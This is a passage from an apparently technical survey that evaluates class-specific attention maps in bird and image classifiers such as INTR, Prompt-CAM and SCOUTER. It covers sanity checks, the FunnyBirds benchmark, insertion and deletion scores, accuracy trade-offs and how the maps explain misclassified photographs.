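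Repeating Serrano and Smith's test on a bird classifier would require a different measure. Their texts had five or ten possible labels, and they warn that a changed prediction is too coarse a signal when there are so many labels that almost anything might change it. CUB has 200 species, many of them alike, so a small loss of attention could change the prediction from one gull species to another. Serrano and Smith also note that an important item might push the model towards a label other than the one it predicts, which their test doesn't measure. This is easier to study in a model with class queries, because each label has its own map and logit. One could delete the brightest patch from the cowbird's map and record how the cowbird's logit changes, whether or not the prediction does.

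### Randomising the model's parameters

A map might look convincing even if it had nothing to do with what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, show that an edge detector, which involves no training, produces pictures strikingly similar to some published explanations. They propose two tests. The first replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the map after each step with the original. The second trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorising them. If a mapping method explains what a network has learned about the labels, its map for this network should differ from its map for one trained on the correct labels.

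Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed the first because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. The maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also stayed almost the same. With other methods, including integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that visual inspection alone can be misleading, and most of the published evidence on INTR and Prompt-CAM consists of maps for readers to inspect.

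The verdict can depend on the similarity measure. On an ImageNet network, one measure of structural similarity grouped Grad-CAM with the two methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results also depend on the images. It uses pictures of two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Both methods pass this modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A photograph of a single bird is harder to judge, because a map could cover the bird for reasons unrelated to the label.

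The formulas for INTR and Prompt-CAM predict part of the first test's result. In both models, the shared output vector w comes after the attention, so the first step of the test, which randomises the output layer, would make every logit meaningless but leave every attention map unchanged. Randomising the value matrix in the last attention layer would have the same effect. The maps should change once the randomisation reaches the class queries or the matrices that turn queries and patches into attention weights. The products of attention and patch score, sₙαₙ(c), would change from the first step, because sₙ is calculated from w and the value matrix.

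Shuffling the labels would be particularly informative for Prompt-CAM because the features of its frozen DINO backbone separate the parts of an object before Prompt-CAM learns any species. If prompts trained on shuffled labels still attended to wings and bellies, much of the usual maps' tidy appearance would come from the backbone. However, Prompt-CAM trains only its prompts and w, which may be too few parameters to memorise thousands of random labels.

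### Synthetic birds with removable parts

With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which parts a classifier should rely on, and it is hard to cleanly remove a part such as a bird's beak. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids both problems by using computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings, attached to a neutral body. There are 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which can form 2,592 combinations. The researchers picked 50 of these at random as species. The data set has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints.

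A computer can draw the same scene with or without a part, which makes it easy to measure the part's effect on a label's logit. One test in *FunnyBirds* removes each part in turn, ranks the parts by how far the logit falls, and compares this ranking with the explanation's ranking. For an attention map, a part's importance could be the total attention weight on it.

Another test could check, on hundreds of images, whether the map for a rejected species marks where that species and the photograph look alike, as Paul and colleagues interpret it. The test takes a bird and two wrong species, each of which shares exactly two parts with the bird, with no overlap between the pairs. For example, one species might have the same beak and wings, and the other the same feet and tail. The first species' map should then give more weight to the beak and wings than the second species' map does, and less to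 the feet and tail. Images count only if removing the parts confirms that the model uses them in this way.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. The best overall was BagNet, a network that scores small pieces of the image largely independently of one another, which fits the earlier argument that mixing information between patches makes maps less reliable. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when they found the right parts. Two further results bear on explanations of rejected labels:

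- Discarding the signs of a method called integrated gradients made its maps slightly worse at distinguishing one label's parts from another's. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative values, which softmax attention maps lack, help to identify regions that don't belong to a label.
- The region-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues often exchanged the wrong pieces. Even when two birds had the same viewpoint and differed in a single part, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair didn't involve the same part in both images.

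None of the 24 combinations includes a model with class queries, and neither do the experiments of Serrano and Smith, who studied text, or those of Adebayo and colleagues. Chowdhury and colleagues report no randomisation test or synthetic benchmark for Prompt-CAM, and Paul and colleagues describe neither for INTR. The claim that these models' maps are faithful has therefore not been checked with the tests on which several established methods did badly.

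*FunnyBirds* measures a part's importance by removing that part alone, which gives the right ranking only if the model handles each part separately. The dataset's 50 species use only 50 of 2,592 possible part combinations, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. If either the beak or the tail is enough, removing just one might barely change the logit, and both would seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for a real model, but defend it as a simplification that most explanation methods share. They also include tests that remove several parts together.

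### When edited images are unlike the training data

The main objection to all of these experiments is that an edited input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a grey square replaces a bird's wing and the prediction changes, the cause may be the loss of the wing or the presence of the square. The ptarmigan photograph described earlier shows that this can happen.

One way to address this is to make the edit realistic, either by filling the gap with plausible content or, as with INTR and Prompt-CAM, by imitating another species. In three of the four trait edits, the model then predicted the species the researchers were imitating. Traces of retouching could easily make a model stop predicting the correct species, but they are less likely to make it predict the imitated one. This argument doesn't apply to INTR's blackbird, because Paul and colleagues describe only removing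 its spots, not imitating another species. The three successes are also weaker evidence if the researchers picked examples in which the edit worked.

Hesse and colleagues instead add birds with missing parts to the training set. If a bird without a beak could belong to several species, the training target gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. This almost completely removes the objection that edited images are unlike the training data, but only for models trained this way. Training on incomplete birds may also make a model rely on more parts than it otherwise would, so the results may not apply to a model trained on ordinary photographs.

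Edits to the attention weights face the same objection, because they can produce vectors that the later layers never processed in training. Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, because otherwise the output would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurs in training. The uniform maps in Prompt-CAM's procedure also sum to one, but a head that normally focuses on a small red spot may never produce an even average over the whole picture. Flattening eight heads at once takes the model further from what it learned to handle. Some of the fall in the true label's probability could come from these unfamiliar vectors rather than from the loss of the trait. Replacing a head's map with its map from a different photograph would be a useful comparison, since it would misdirect the attention while keeping it as concentrated as usual.

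Synthetic birds raise the opposite concern, that the whole data set is unlike real photographs. Hesse and colleagues found that more realistic backgrounds and textured parts hardly affected their measurements, because the networks learned to ignore these details. They still recommend using *FunnyBirds* alongside benchmarks on natural images.

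## Measured comparisons with other localisation methods

Editing single photographs can test one map closely but can't rank methods, so researchers automate the edits over a whole test set and summarise the results in a few scores per method. SCOUTER, INTR and Prompt-CAM all score better than Grad-CAM in their developers' tests. In the SCOUTER and Prompt-CAM tests, however, the rival maps explain a different classifier, so a better score may reflect the classifier as much as the map.

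### How the rival methods make their maps

Perturbation methods change the image and record what happens to the output. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, covers the image with thousands of random masks, each hiding some regions, and runs the classifier on every masked copy. A pixel's value is the label's average probability over the masks that leave that pixel visible:

value(x, y) = Σᵢ p(c given the image under mask i) Mᵢ(x, y) / Σᵢ Mᵢ(x, y)

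Here Mᵢ(x, y) is 1 where mask i leaves the pixel visible and 0 where it hides it. Suppose the average probability of "Bronzed Cowbird" is 0.20 over all the masks but 0.08 over those that show an oriole's orange belly. The belly has a value of 0.08, which is below the overall average, so showing it makes the label less probable. The regions with the lowest values in a RISE map can therefore mark evidence against a label, but a reader needs the overall average to identify them as such. One set of masked images works for all labels because each run returns every label's probability.

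Extremal perturbation (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) finds the smooth region of a chosen size, such as 10% of the image, that keeps the label's score highest when the rest of the image is blurred. For a rejected label, the result is the region of that size that most supports the label. The result can't be blank because its area is fixed, and a softmax attention map can't be blank either.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with the exchange of information between patches. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, describes it as combining attention across layers to show how information flows. The method multiplies the attention tables of all the layers:

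R = Â_L × … × Â₁, with Âₗ = (Aₗ + I)/2

Aₗ holds the weights that each token gives every other token in layer l, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection. Suppose the last layer gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. In the layer before, patch 1 took 70% of its content from patch 2 and kept 30% of its own, while patch 2 kept all of its own. Rollout then gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and patch 2 a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76, so the rollout map peaks on patch 2 even though the last layer's map peaks on patch 1.

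Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs, so it traces where information could have come from but not how that information affected a score. In a standard vision transformer, it starts from the [CLS] token and gives every label the same map. Starting from a class prompt in Prompt-CAM would give each label its own map, which might show whether a highlighted patch of sky was carrying information from the bird.

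Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from one label's logit and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to their contributions. Other methods use gradients to make an attention map specific to a label. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists two of them. Grad-SAM weights attention maps by a label's gradients, and gradient attention rollout uses gradients when combining layers. Most methods derived from CAM discard negative values. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) keeps them in BiCAM, a method for vision transformers, so one map shows both support for a label and evidence against it.

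Prototype networks build the explanation into the classifier. For each label, ProtoPNet (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) learns a fixed number of prototypes, which are vectors that represent typical parts. It compares every prototype with every patch of a new image, keeps each prototype's highest similarity score, and calculates the logits from these scores. Suppose "Bronzed Cowbird" has one prototype for a black wing and one for a dark breast, and an oriole photograph matches them with scores of 3.0 and 0.4. The low second score records missing evidence for the label, which an attention map for "Bronzed Cowbird" can't do. This is useful only if the prototype represents a dark breast and each patch vector describes its own location, so the earlier doubts about mixed patch features apply here too.

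Paul and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet needs several training stages. When a vision transformer replaces its convolutional network, the prototypes tend to match the background more than the object, and their matches on the object are often scattered. ProtoPFormer (2022) is an attempt to correct this.

Paul and colleagues compare INTR with ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoTree, a tree-shaped variant, on a photograph of a Painted Bunting. INTR's top three maps highlight details as small as the patterns on the beak and eyes, and INTR doesn't need the size of a part to be set in advance. Chowdhury and colleagues make a similar comparison on a Lazuli Bunting and find that the prototype methods often return to the same few traits. Both comparisons rely on looking at figures. Neither paper gives insertion or deletion scores for a prototype network, and the measured comparisons cover only post-hoc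 methods.

### What the scores measure

To compute the deletion score, the researchers remove an image's pixels in order from highest to lowest value on the map, recording the classifier's probability for the label after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score is better. For insertion, they start from an image without detail and add the pixels back in the same order, and a higher score is better.

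In an invented example, an image has four equal parts and the label starts with a probability of 0.9. If removing the parts in the order one map ranks them lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the area under the probability curve is 0.21. If another map's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.56. The smaller area means the first map is better at finding the pixels that this classifier needs for this label.

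The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image, but use a constant value for deleted pixels. If both tests used the same replacement, a random order would get the same average score in both, because adding 30% of the pixels at random leaves the same kind of image as deleting 70% at random. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) includes a random order as a control, which scores 0.605 on insertion and 0.211 on deletion. A random order contains no information about the hand, so the difference of almost 0.4 presumably comes from the replacement pixels.

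On the same classifier, Grad-CAM scores 0.888 on insertion and 0.081 on deletion, which is 0.283 and 0.130 better than the random order. These differences are more informative than the raw scores, because a reader who saw only the random map's insertion score of about 0.6 might think the map was fairly good. None of the tests of SCOUTER, INTR or Prompt-CAM includes a random order.

Box precision measures whether a map falls on the object. It is the share of the map's total weight that lies inside a rectangle that people have drawn around the object:

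precision = (sum of the map's values inside the box) / (sum of the map's values over the whole image)

Infidelity and sensitivity come from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019). Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the image. If δ is the change made to the pixels, a is the map and f is the model's output, it is the average of

(δ · a − [f(x) − f(x − δ)])²

over many changes. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. Lower values are better for both, but a map that never changes has perfect sensitivity even if it has nothing to do with the model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) raises this possibility for DenseNet, a convolutional network whose Grad-CAM maps were very stable but did worse on deletion. They may have highlighted the same irrelevant region every time.

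### SCOUTER on 100 ImageNet categories

Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and six SCOUTER models, three positive and three negative, on the first 100 ImageNet categories. All seven use the same type of convolutional network, and each score is an average over three runs. The other methods' maps all come from the ordinary classifier. As before, positive maps are for the true label and negative maps are for the label least similar to it.

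| Map | Box precision | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.719 | 0.502 | 0.074 |
| RISE | 0.557 | 0.691 | 0.490 | 0.155 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.521 | 0.210 |
| I-GOS | 0.847 | 0.684 | 0.302 | 0.610 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 1 | 0.849 | 0.751 | 0.175 | 0.080 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.926 | 0.765 | 0.271 | 0.115 |
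| **Negative** | | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.654 | 0.629 | 0.728 | 0.549 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.648 | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.059 |
| RISE | 0.449 | 0.450 | 0.708 | 0.061 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.639 | 0.209 | 0.763 | 0.873 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 1 | 0.824 | 0.734 | 0.197 | 0.057 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.894 | 0.696 | 0.429 | 0.150 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.810 | 0.673 | 0.733 | 0.190 |

(I-GOS is a perturbation method that uses gradients to find a small mask.)

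With λ = 3, SCOUTER's positive maps beat Grad-CAM's on all four scores, most of all on deletion. Its lead over the best other method on each score is smaller, and extremal perturbation has higher box precision than SCOUTER at this setting. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scores 0.731 on insertion, and I-GOS scores 0.302 on deletion. No other method does well on all four scores; extremal perturbation's maps, for example, fall mostly on the object but do slightly worse than Grad-CAM's on deletion.

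The negative scores depend much more on λ, the weight of the area penalty. As λ rises from 1 to 10, the deletion score worsens from 0.197 to 0.733, which is no better than Grad-CAM's 0.728. Li and colleagues used λ = 10 for the comparison of explained area and class similarity described earlier, so the setting that gave the expected order of areas also produced the negative maps with the worst deletion score.

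It is also unclear how well these scores measure evidence against a label. Li and colleagues describe insertion and deletion as changes in the model's accuracy, and values such as 0.734 are far too high to be the probability of the least similar label, so the scores apparently measure how well the model still recognises the true label. If the least similar label for a hen is a fish, removing the hen's head would count as a success if the model then failed to recognise a hen, even if "fish" became no more probable. A direct test would check that the rejected label's own score rises as the evidence against it is removed.

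Li and colleagues chose the least similar label because it usually gives strong and consistent negative maps. But people are more likely to ask why a model rejected a label that looked plausible. There are no localisation scores for similar labels.

The same comparison also shows how much these scores depend on the dim parts of a map. Li and colleagues tested whether a simple cut-off could replace the area penalty by taking the maps of SS-CAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, and keeping only values of at least 0.2. The average area fell from 0.106 to 0.050 and box precision rose from 0.790 to 0.824, but insertion fell from 0.714 to 0.601 and deletion worsened from 0.457 to 0.778.

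Li and colleagues take this as a large loss of explanatory power, but the results probably worsened because the cut-off sets every pixel below it to zero, which erases the order of those pixels. Pixels above the cut-off keep their order, so the first steps of both tests should be the same as before. SCOUTER's sigmoid weights are never exactly zero, so even its smallest maps rank every region. Part of its advantage over the thresholded maps may therefore come from differences between dark regions that no reader could see.

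### A box around the object as a standard

Box precision counts any part of a map inside the rectangle as correct, including the parts on background in its corners. If the box covers 40% of a picture, a uniform map has a precision of 0.40, so large objects raise every method's score. The comparison doesn't report this uniform-map baseline.

Precision is too coarse a measure for species that differ in a small trait. Suppose a classifier identifies a Red-winged Blackbird by its red wing patch. A map that covers only the patch has a precision of 1, but so does a map that covers only the feet. A box or outline around the correct part would provide a stricter test, as the labelled body parts do in the comparison of DiffCAM with other methods. Even then, the label marks where a person would look, and the classifier may use something else.

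Box precision can also penalise a faithful map. If a classifier recognises a bird species by the reeds behind the bird, a faithful map highlights the reeds, which lie outside the box, and scores low, while a misleading map that highlights the bird scores high.

The standard is even more doubtful for negative maps. Open water behind a bird may be good evidence that it isn't a woodland species, but the water lies largely outside the box. When the reason for rejecting a label is a missing trait, there may be no correct place to mark. SCOUTER's precision of 0.894 therefore shows that the negative maps fall mostly on or near the object, but not that the highlighted parts count against the least similar label in particular.

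*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) measures both location and faithfulness in a single model, which outlines foot ulcers in photographs. On average, 87.1% of the weight in the Grad-CAM maps fell on the ulcer, and these maps matched the ulcers better than attention rollout did. Rollout scored slightly better on deletion (0.0184 against 0.0203, where lower is better), and the two methods tied on insertion. The study concludes that rollout represents the model's internal computation more faithfully. The evidence for that is weak, with 50 images and a p-value of 0.058, but Grad-CAM's better match with the ulcers did not bring a better deletion score.

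The study of sign language recognition had a similar result. The Grad-CAM++ maps stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond. The Grad-CAM maps did better on both insertion (0.888 against 0.774) and deletion (0.081 against 0.110). According to the study, the network combines evidence from the whole hand, so a tighter map describes that evidence less accurately.

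### Prompt-CAM and INTR on bird photographs

Chowdhury and colleagues measured insertion and deletion on the CUB birds. In the January 2025 preprint, Prompt-CAM has the best result on both:

| Method | Classifier | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | linear probe | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Layer-CAM | linear probe | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Eigen-CAM | linear probe | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Prompt-CAM | Prompt-CAM | 0.61 | 0.09 |

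A linear probe is a classification layer trained on top of a frozen network, here the same DINO backbone that Prompt-CAM uses. Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM but weights each position separately. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern of variation in the features and doesn't use the label, so its poor scores are unsurprising. Prompt-CAM beats Layer-CAM, the next-best method, by 0.07 on insertion and 0.04 on deletion.

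Prompt-CAM produces twelve maps per label, but the tests need a single ranking of the pixels. Chowdhury and colleagues don't explain how they merged the maps. An average over heads could rank the pixels well even if several of the individual maps, which are what readers see, were poor explanations.

INTR's results on CUB are better still:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.31 |
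| RISE | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| INTR | 0.786 | 0.01 |

Paul and colleagues used the 3,582 test photographs that both INTR and a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They scored all three methods on the ResNet-50, so differences in score can't come from using different classifiers. But this means that INTR's maps, which are meant to explain INTR, were tested on another model. They could score well because they locate traits that are useful to any bird classifier, even if INTR itself relied on something else. Paul and colleagues also note that the two measures were designed for post-hoc methods.

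A deletion score of 0.01 is very low. If the ResNet-50 initially gave the correct label a probability of 0.8, and this fell in a straight line, it would have to reach zero after losing only 2.5% of the image, or about 24 of the 950 positions on INTR's grid. Grad-CAM, which uses the ResNet-50's own gradients, scored 0.31. INTR's maps may pick out the few details on which the ResNet-50 depends. Or many small, scattered gaps may disrupt a convolutional network more than one large gap does, as the ptarmigan example suggested for unnatural patches. Deleting equally small and scattered positions at random would help to separate these explanations, but Paul and colleagues don't report such a control.

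Neither test measures the maps of rejected labels. Using only photographs that both classifiers got right also excludes every case in which a reader might want to know why INTR rejected the correct label.

### When the map and the classifier change together

The tests of SCOUTER and Prompt-CAM have the opposite problem to INTR's. They compare each new model's maps with maps from a different classifier. Insertion and deletion scores depend on both the map and the classifier, so a difference in scores may not be due to the maps alone.

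In the invented deletion example, the better map had an area of 0.21. Suppose a second classifier can recognise the same bird from either its belly or its wings. Removing the belly has less effect on this classifier. Even with the best possible deletion order, the probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which gives an area of 0.41, so a perfect map of the second classifier would score worse than a mediocre map of the first.

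SCOUTER's area penalty trains the model to rely on fewer and smaller regions, so its confidence may fall sooner than the ordinary classifier's when parts of the image are deleted in any reasonable order. If that were the whole explanation, a stronger penalty should always lower the deletion score, but the score rises between λ = 3 and λ = 10.

The infidelity scores of the positive maps also suggest that the classifier matters. Six of the rival methods, including CAM, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, explain the same classifier and score between 0.1035 and 0.1042, although their maps differ greatly in size and location. SCOUTER's maps come from other classifiers and score lower, from 0.080 to 0.095. The measure may therefore depend mainly on the classifier or on the scale of the maps.

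Prompt-CAM and the linear probe share a frozen backbone, so they are more alike. But Prompt-CAM adds prompts that change the patch features, and it is less accurate on CUB. If the test included photographs that a model misclassified, the less accurate model would tend to give the true label a lower probability before anything was deleted, which by itself reduces the deletion score. The same effect would also reduce the insertion score, so it can't explain why Prompt-CAM's insertion score is higher.

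Localisation methods are best compared on the same model. Researchers could calculate Grad-CAM maps for Prompt-CAM's logits and test them against its attention maps, or do the same with SCOUTER. Neither paper reports this comparison. Deleting parts of the image in random order would also show how quickly each model's predictions collapse when no map guides the deletion.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* partly separates the two effects. Attention rollout on a small vision transformer had less than half the deletion score of Grad-CAM on either of two families of convolutional networks, and also the best insertion score. As with SCOUTER, both the map and the model had changed, so the study added Grad-CAM maps and last-layer attention maps for the transformer. It concludes that access to the model's own attention and the combination of several layers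 both contributed materially to the gap, but calls this breakdown only partial. If combining layers also helps models with class queries, INTR's last-layer figures may leave out useful information.

These independent evaluations from 2025 and 2026 examine post-hoc maps of other models in medicine, sign language and factory inspection. They give reasons to treat the scores with caution, but they don't confirm or contradict the published results for SCOUTER, INTR or Prompt-CAM.

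### Accuracy

Class-specific attention explains only the model that contains it. Somebody who wants to know why an existing ResNet-50 rejected a label has to use a post-hoc method, or replace the ResNet-50 with a model such as INTR and accept that model's accuracy. On most data sets, the replacement is less accurate:

| Data set | ResNet-50 | INTR | Linear probe | Prompt-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
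| CUB | 83.8% | 71.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% |
| Birds-525 | 98.5% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Stanford Dogs | 77.1% | 72.5% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Oxford Pet | 89.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 87.6% |

INTR's accuracy is furthest below the ResNet-50's on CUB. Paul and colleagues attribute this to complex backgrounds and small objects rather than to the similarity of the species, because INTR is only slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50 on Birds-525, whose photographs often show the bird close up. On their other data sets, INTR is 4.8 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet-50 for aircraft, 2.5 for cars and 0.6 for butterflies, but 9.2 points more accurate for fish.

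A stronger encoder recovers most of the loss. With a very large vision transformer, INTR reaches 83.2% on CUB, nearly equal to the ResNet-50's result. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary classifier on the same transformer, which might well do better.

The number of decoder layers also affects accuracy. INTR's accuracy on CUB is 71.75% with six layers, 68.39% with four and 69.07% with seven. The argument that attention explains the score applies exactly only to a simplified model with one layer. The four-layer decoder is the closest to that model that Paul and colleagues tested, and it is more than three percentage points less accurate than the six-layer one.

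The supplement to the published Prompt-CAM conference paper gives somewhat higher accuracies than the preprint. In a table there, Chowdhury and colleagues list 73.2% on CUB, 81.1% on dogs and 91.3% on pets, although the accompanying text still has 71.9% for CUB. With BioCLIP, a backbone trained on pictures of living things, Prompt-CAM reaches 84.0% on CUB. On dogs, it does worse with BioCLIP (73.1%) than with DINO, so the best backbone depends on the subject.

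SCOUTER loses less accuracy, but in tests with fewer classes. On the 100 ImageNet categories, the positive version reaches 79.9% and the negative version 79.5%, compared with 80.8% for the ordinary classifier. On 100 of the 200 CUB species, the positive version reaches 73.6% and the negative version 74.9%, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary classifier. With a larger backbone, the positive version's loss on CUB grows to 3.8 percentage points.

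### Scale and computing costs

Because SCOUTER's training is unstable beyond 100 categories, Li and colleagues trained each model five times on the larger sets. Some runs with fewer than 400 categories matched the ordinary classifier, while others failed and had low accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that, as categories are added, it gets harder to find features that appear in every image of one category and in no other. The full CUB data set, which is used for species identification, has twice as many labels as SCOUTER can reliably learn.

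With 100 categories, SCOUTER needs 0.6% more computation than the ordinary classifier and has slightly fewer parameters, so computing power doesn't explain the instability. Each additional label adds a slot of 64 numbers, compared with 2,048 weights in an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.

INTR is limited by how quickly its computation grows with the number of labels. Each attention head in each decoder layer compares each class query with every image position and with all the class queries, including itself. This takes C × N + C² comparisons for C labels and N positions.

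| Labels | Query–image comparisons | Query–query comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,500,000 | 100,000,000 |

The table uses INTR's grid of about 950 positions. With more labels than that, the model makes more comparisons between queries than between queries and image positions. This fits Paul and colleagues' warning that the computation required becomes a problem when there are more labels than grid positions. They expect this to matter little in practice, because fine-grained classification usually involves a limited group of similar categories.

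Prompt-CAM trains faster than INTR because its backbone stays frozen, but it also slows down as the number of labels grows. The Deep version adds as many prompts as there are labels to every layer, although only the last layer's prompts have to correspond to labels. A vision transformer with 196 patches and a [CLS] token makes 197², or about 39,000, comparisons per attention head. With 200 prompts it makes about 158,000, and with 1,000 it makes about 1.4 million, or 37 times the original number. Using fewer prompts in the earlier layers should reduce computation, but the effect on accuracy would need testing.

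Once these models have made a prediction, the attention maps for all the labels are available without further computation. Grad-CAM needs one backward pass for each label. Extremal perturbation needs a separate search for each label, and RISE needs thousands of runs per photograph, although the same runs cover all the labels. Someone comparing an oriole photograph with 20 similar species would therefore get the maps much faster from a model with class queries than from the perturbation methods.

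## What the maps show about mistakes, and what they miss

When a classifier mislabels an image, the obvious question is why it rejected the correct label. A model with class queries has already computed the attention maps for that label, and both Paul and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues offer their maps to answer this question. However, they published only a few cases, which they chose themselves, and most of the mistakes they show have more than one plausible cause.

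### How to read a mistake

Chowdhury and colleagues propose displaying and comparing every attention head's maps for the true label and the predicted label. A model with twelve heads produces 24 such maps per photograph. They suggest looking for two causes of a mistake: some traits of the true species may be invisible or unclear, or the bird may seem to have traits of the predicted species, for example because of the light.

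The 24 maps are hard to interpret on their own. If a cowbird map ignores the breast of a misclassified cowbird, this matters only if the same head covers the breast when the model classifies cowbirds correctly. A fuller procedure would have five steps:

1. Display the true label's maps for several photographs of that species that the model gets right, and note which part each head usually covers.
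2. Display the same heads' maps for the misclassified photograph, and note which heads have moved.
3. Display the predicted label's maps for the misclassified photograph, and compare them with that label's maps on photographs of its own species.
4. Check what the photograph contains under each bright region. It may be a trait of either species, a part that both share, or background.
5. Edit the suspected region and run the model again.

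When comparing photographs, the reader has to match the heads by number, because many figures show only the top few maps, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that the top heads can differ from one photograph to the next. The second map in one row may come from a different head than the second map in the row below.

It is also unclear which heads matter most in a mistake. The head-flattening procedure described earlier works only on correct predictions, so it can't rank the true label's heads on a misclassified photograph. Flattening the predicted label's heads until the model predicts the true label would show which heads the wrong answer depended on, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't report this variant.

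### Traits that are hidden or missing

Paul and colleagues show four photographs of Painted Buntings with the maps of all eight INTR heads for the label "Painted Bunting". In the three photographs that the model classifies correctly, each head attends to one feature. For example, head 4 attends to the tail pattern and head 5 to the breast colour. In the fourth, which the model misclassifies, the attention is less concentrated and the heads no longer attend to those features. Paul and colleagues conclude that the query failed to locate its species in the image.

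Scattered attention fits this conclusion, since a query that matches no patch much better than the others spreads its weight widely. But a missing trait doesn't have to produce a scattered map, because softmax can create a bright spot even for a label with no support. The figure also includes only the true label's maps, so it doesn't show where attention for the predicted label was focused.

Chowdhury and colleagues looked at photographs that Prompt-CAM misclassifies but a linear probe on the same backbone classifies correctly. Their examples come from four species: the Painted Bunting, the Red-faced Cormorant, the Laysan Albatross and a grosbeak with a red breast. In each case, occlusion, an unusual pose or the lighting makes the species' distinctive traits barely visible. They explain that the linear probe succeeds by using global information such as body shape and background, which Prompt-CAM's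 design discourages.

Based on the accuracies in the preprint, Prompt-CAM misclassifies about 390 more of the 5,795 CUB test photographs than the linear probe does, so there must be at least that many that only the linear probe gets right. The published examples don't show how many of these have a hidden trait. Chowdhury and colleagues also don't show photographs that Prompt-CAM gets right and the linear probe gets wrong. Those would help to separate the effect of hidden traits from ordinary differences between two classifiers.

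In the supplement, Chowdhury and colleagues examine one of these mistakes more closely by comparing two photographs of Painted Buntings. Both models classify the first correctly, and Prompt-CAM's top attention heads cover the bird's blue head, part of its wings, its tail and its red lower belly. Prompt-CAM misclassifies the second, which is poorly lit, taken from farther away, and shows the sex that is less common among CUB's photographs of the species. They attribute the error to the lack of visible traits and call it an interpretable misclassification.

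Another possible explanation is that the bird is female. Female Painted Buntings are green and lack the male's blue head and red belly. If this bird is female, a sharper or brighter photograph wouldn't help, and the model would need more training photographs of females. The maps would look much the same whether the traits were hidden or absent, since they show that the model didn't attend to a red belly, but not why.

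The evidence about the linear probe is weaker. Chowdhury and colleagues show its [CLS] attention maps for misclassified Scarlet Tanagers and note that the maps cover the same body parts in every photograph and so give no insight into the mistakes. But [CLS] attention is class-agnostic and the backbone is frozen, so these maps would be the same whichever labels the probe was trained on. Grad-CAM would produce label-specific maps for the probe, but this comparison doesn't include them.

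For the same reason, the [CLS] maps can't show that the probe recognised the difficult birds by their shape or background. Another figure labels one of the backbone's heads "environment", so the probe probably had access to information about the surroundings. To find out whether the probe used it, one could replace the background and check whether the prediction changes.

### Look-alike species

INTR's other published mistake is a photograph of a Rufous Hummingbird that the model labels as a Ruby-throated Hummingbird. Here, Paul and colleagues show maps for both labels. They find that the photograph looks more similar to the predicted species than to the true one, and they point out that the Rufous Hummingbird's bright orange head isn't clearly visible. The ResNet-50 made the same mistake, which suggests that the photograph is difficult for classifiers in general.

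The meaning of "more pronounced" is less clear here. The figure averages the eight heads, and each label's average map has the same total weight, so the predicted label can't have more attention overall, only attention that is more concentrated or in a more convincing place. Under INTR's formula, the model predicted that label because its attention fell on patches with higher scores, but the figure doesn't show those scores.

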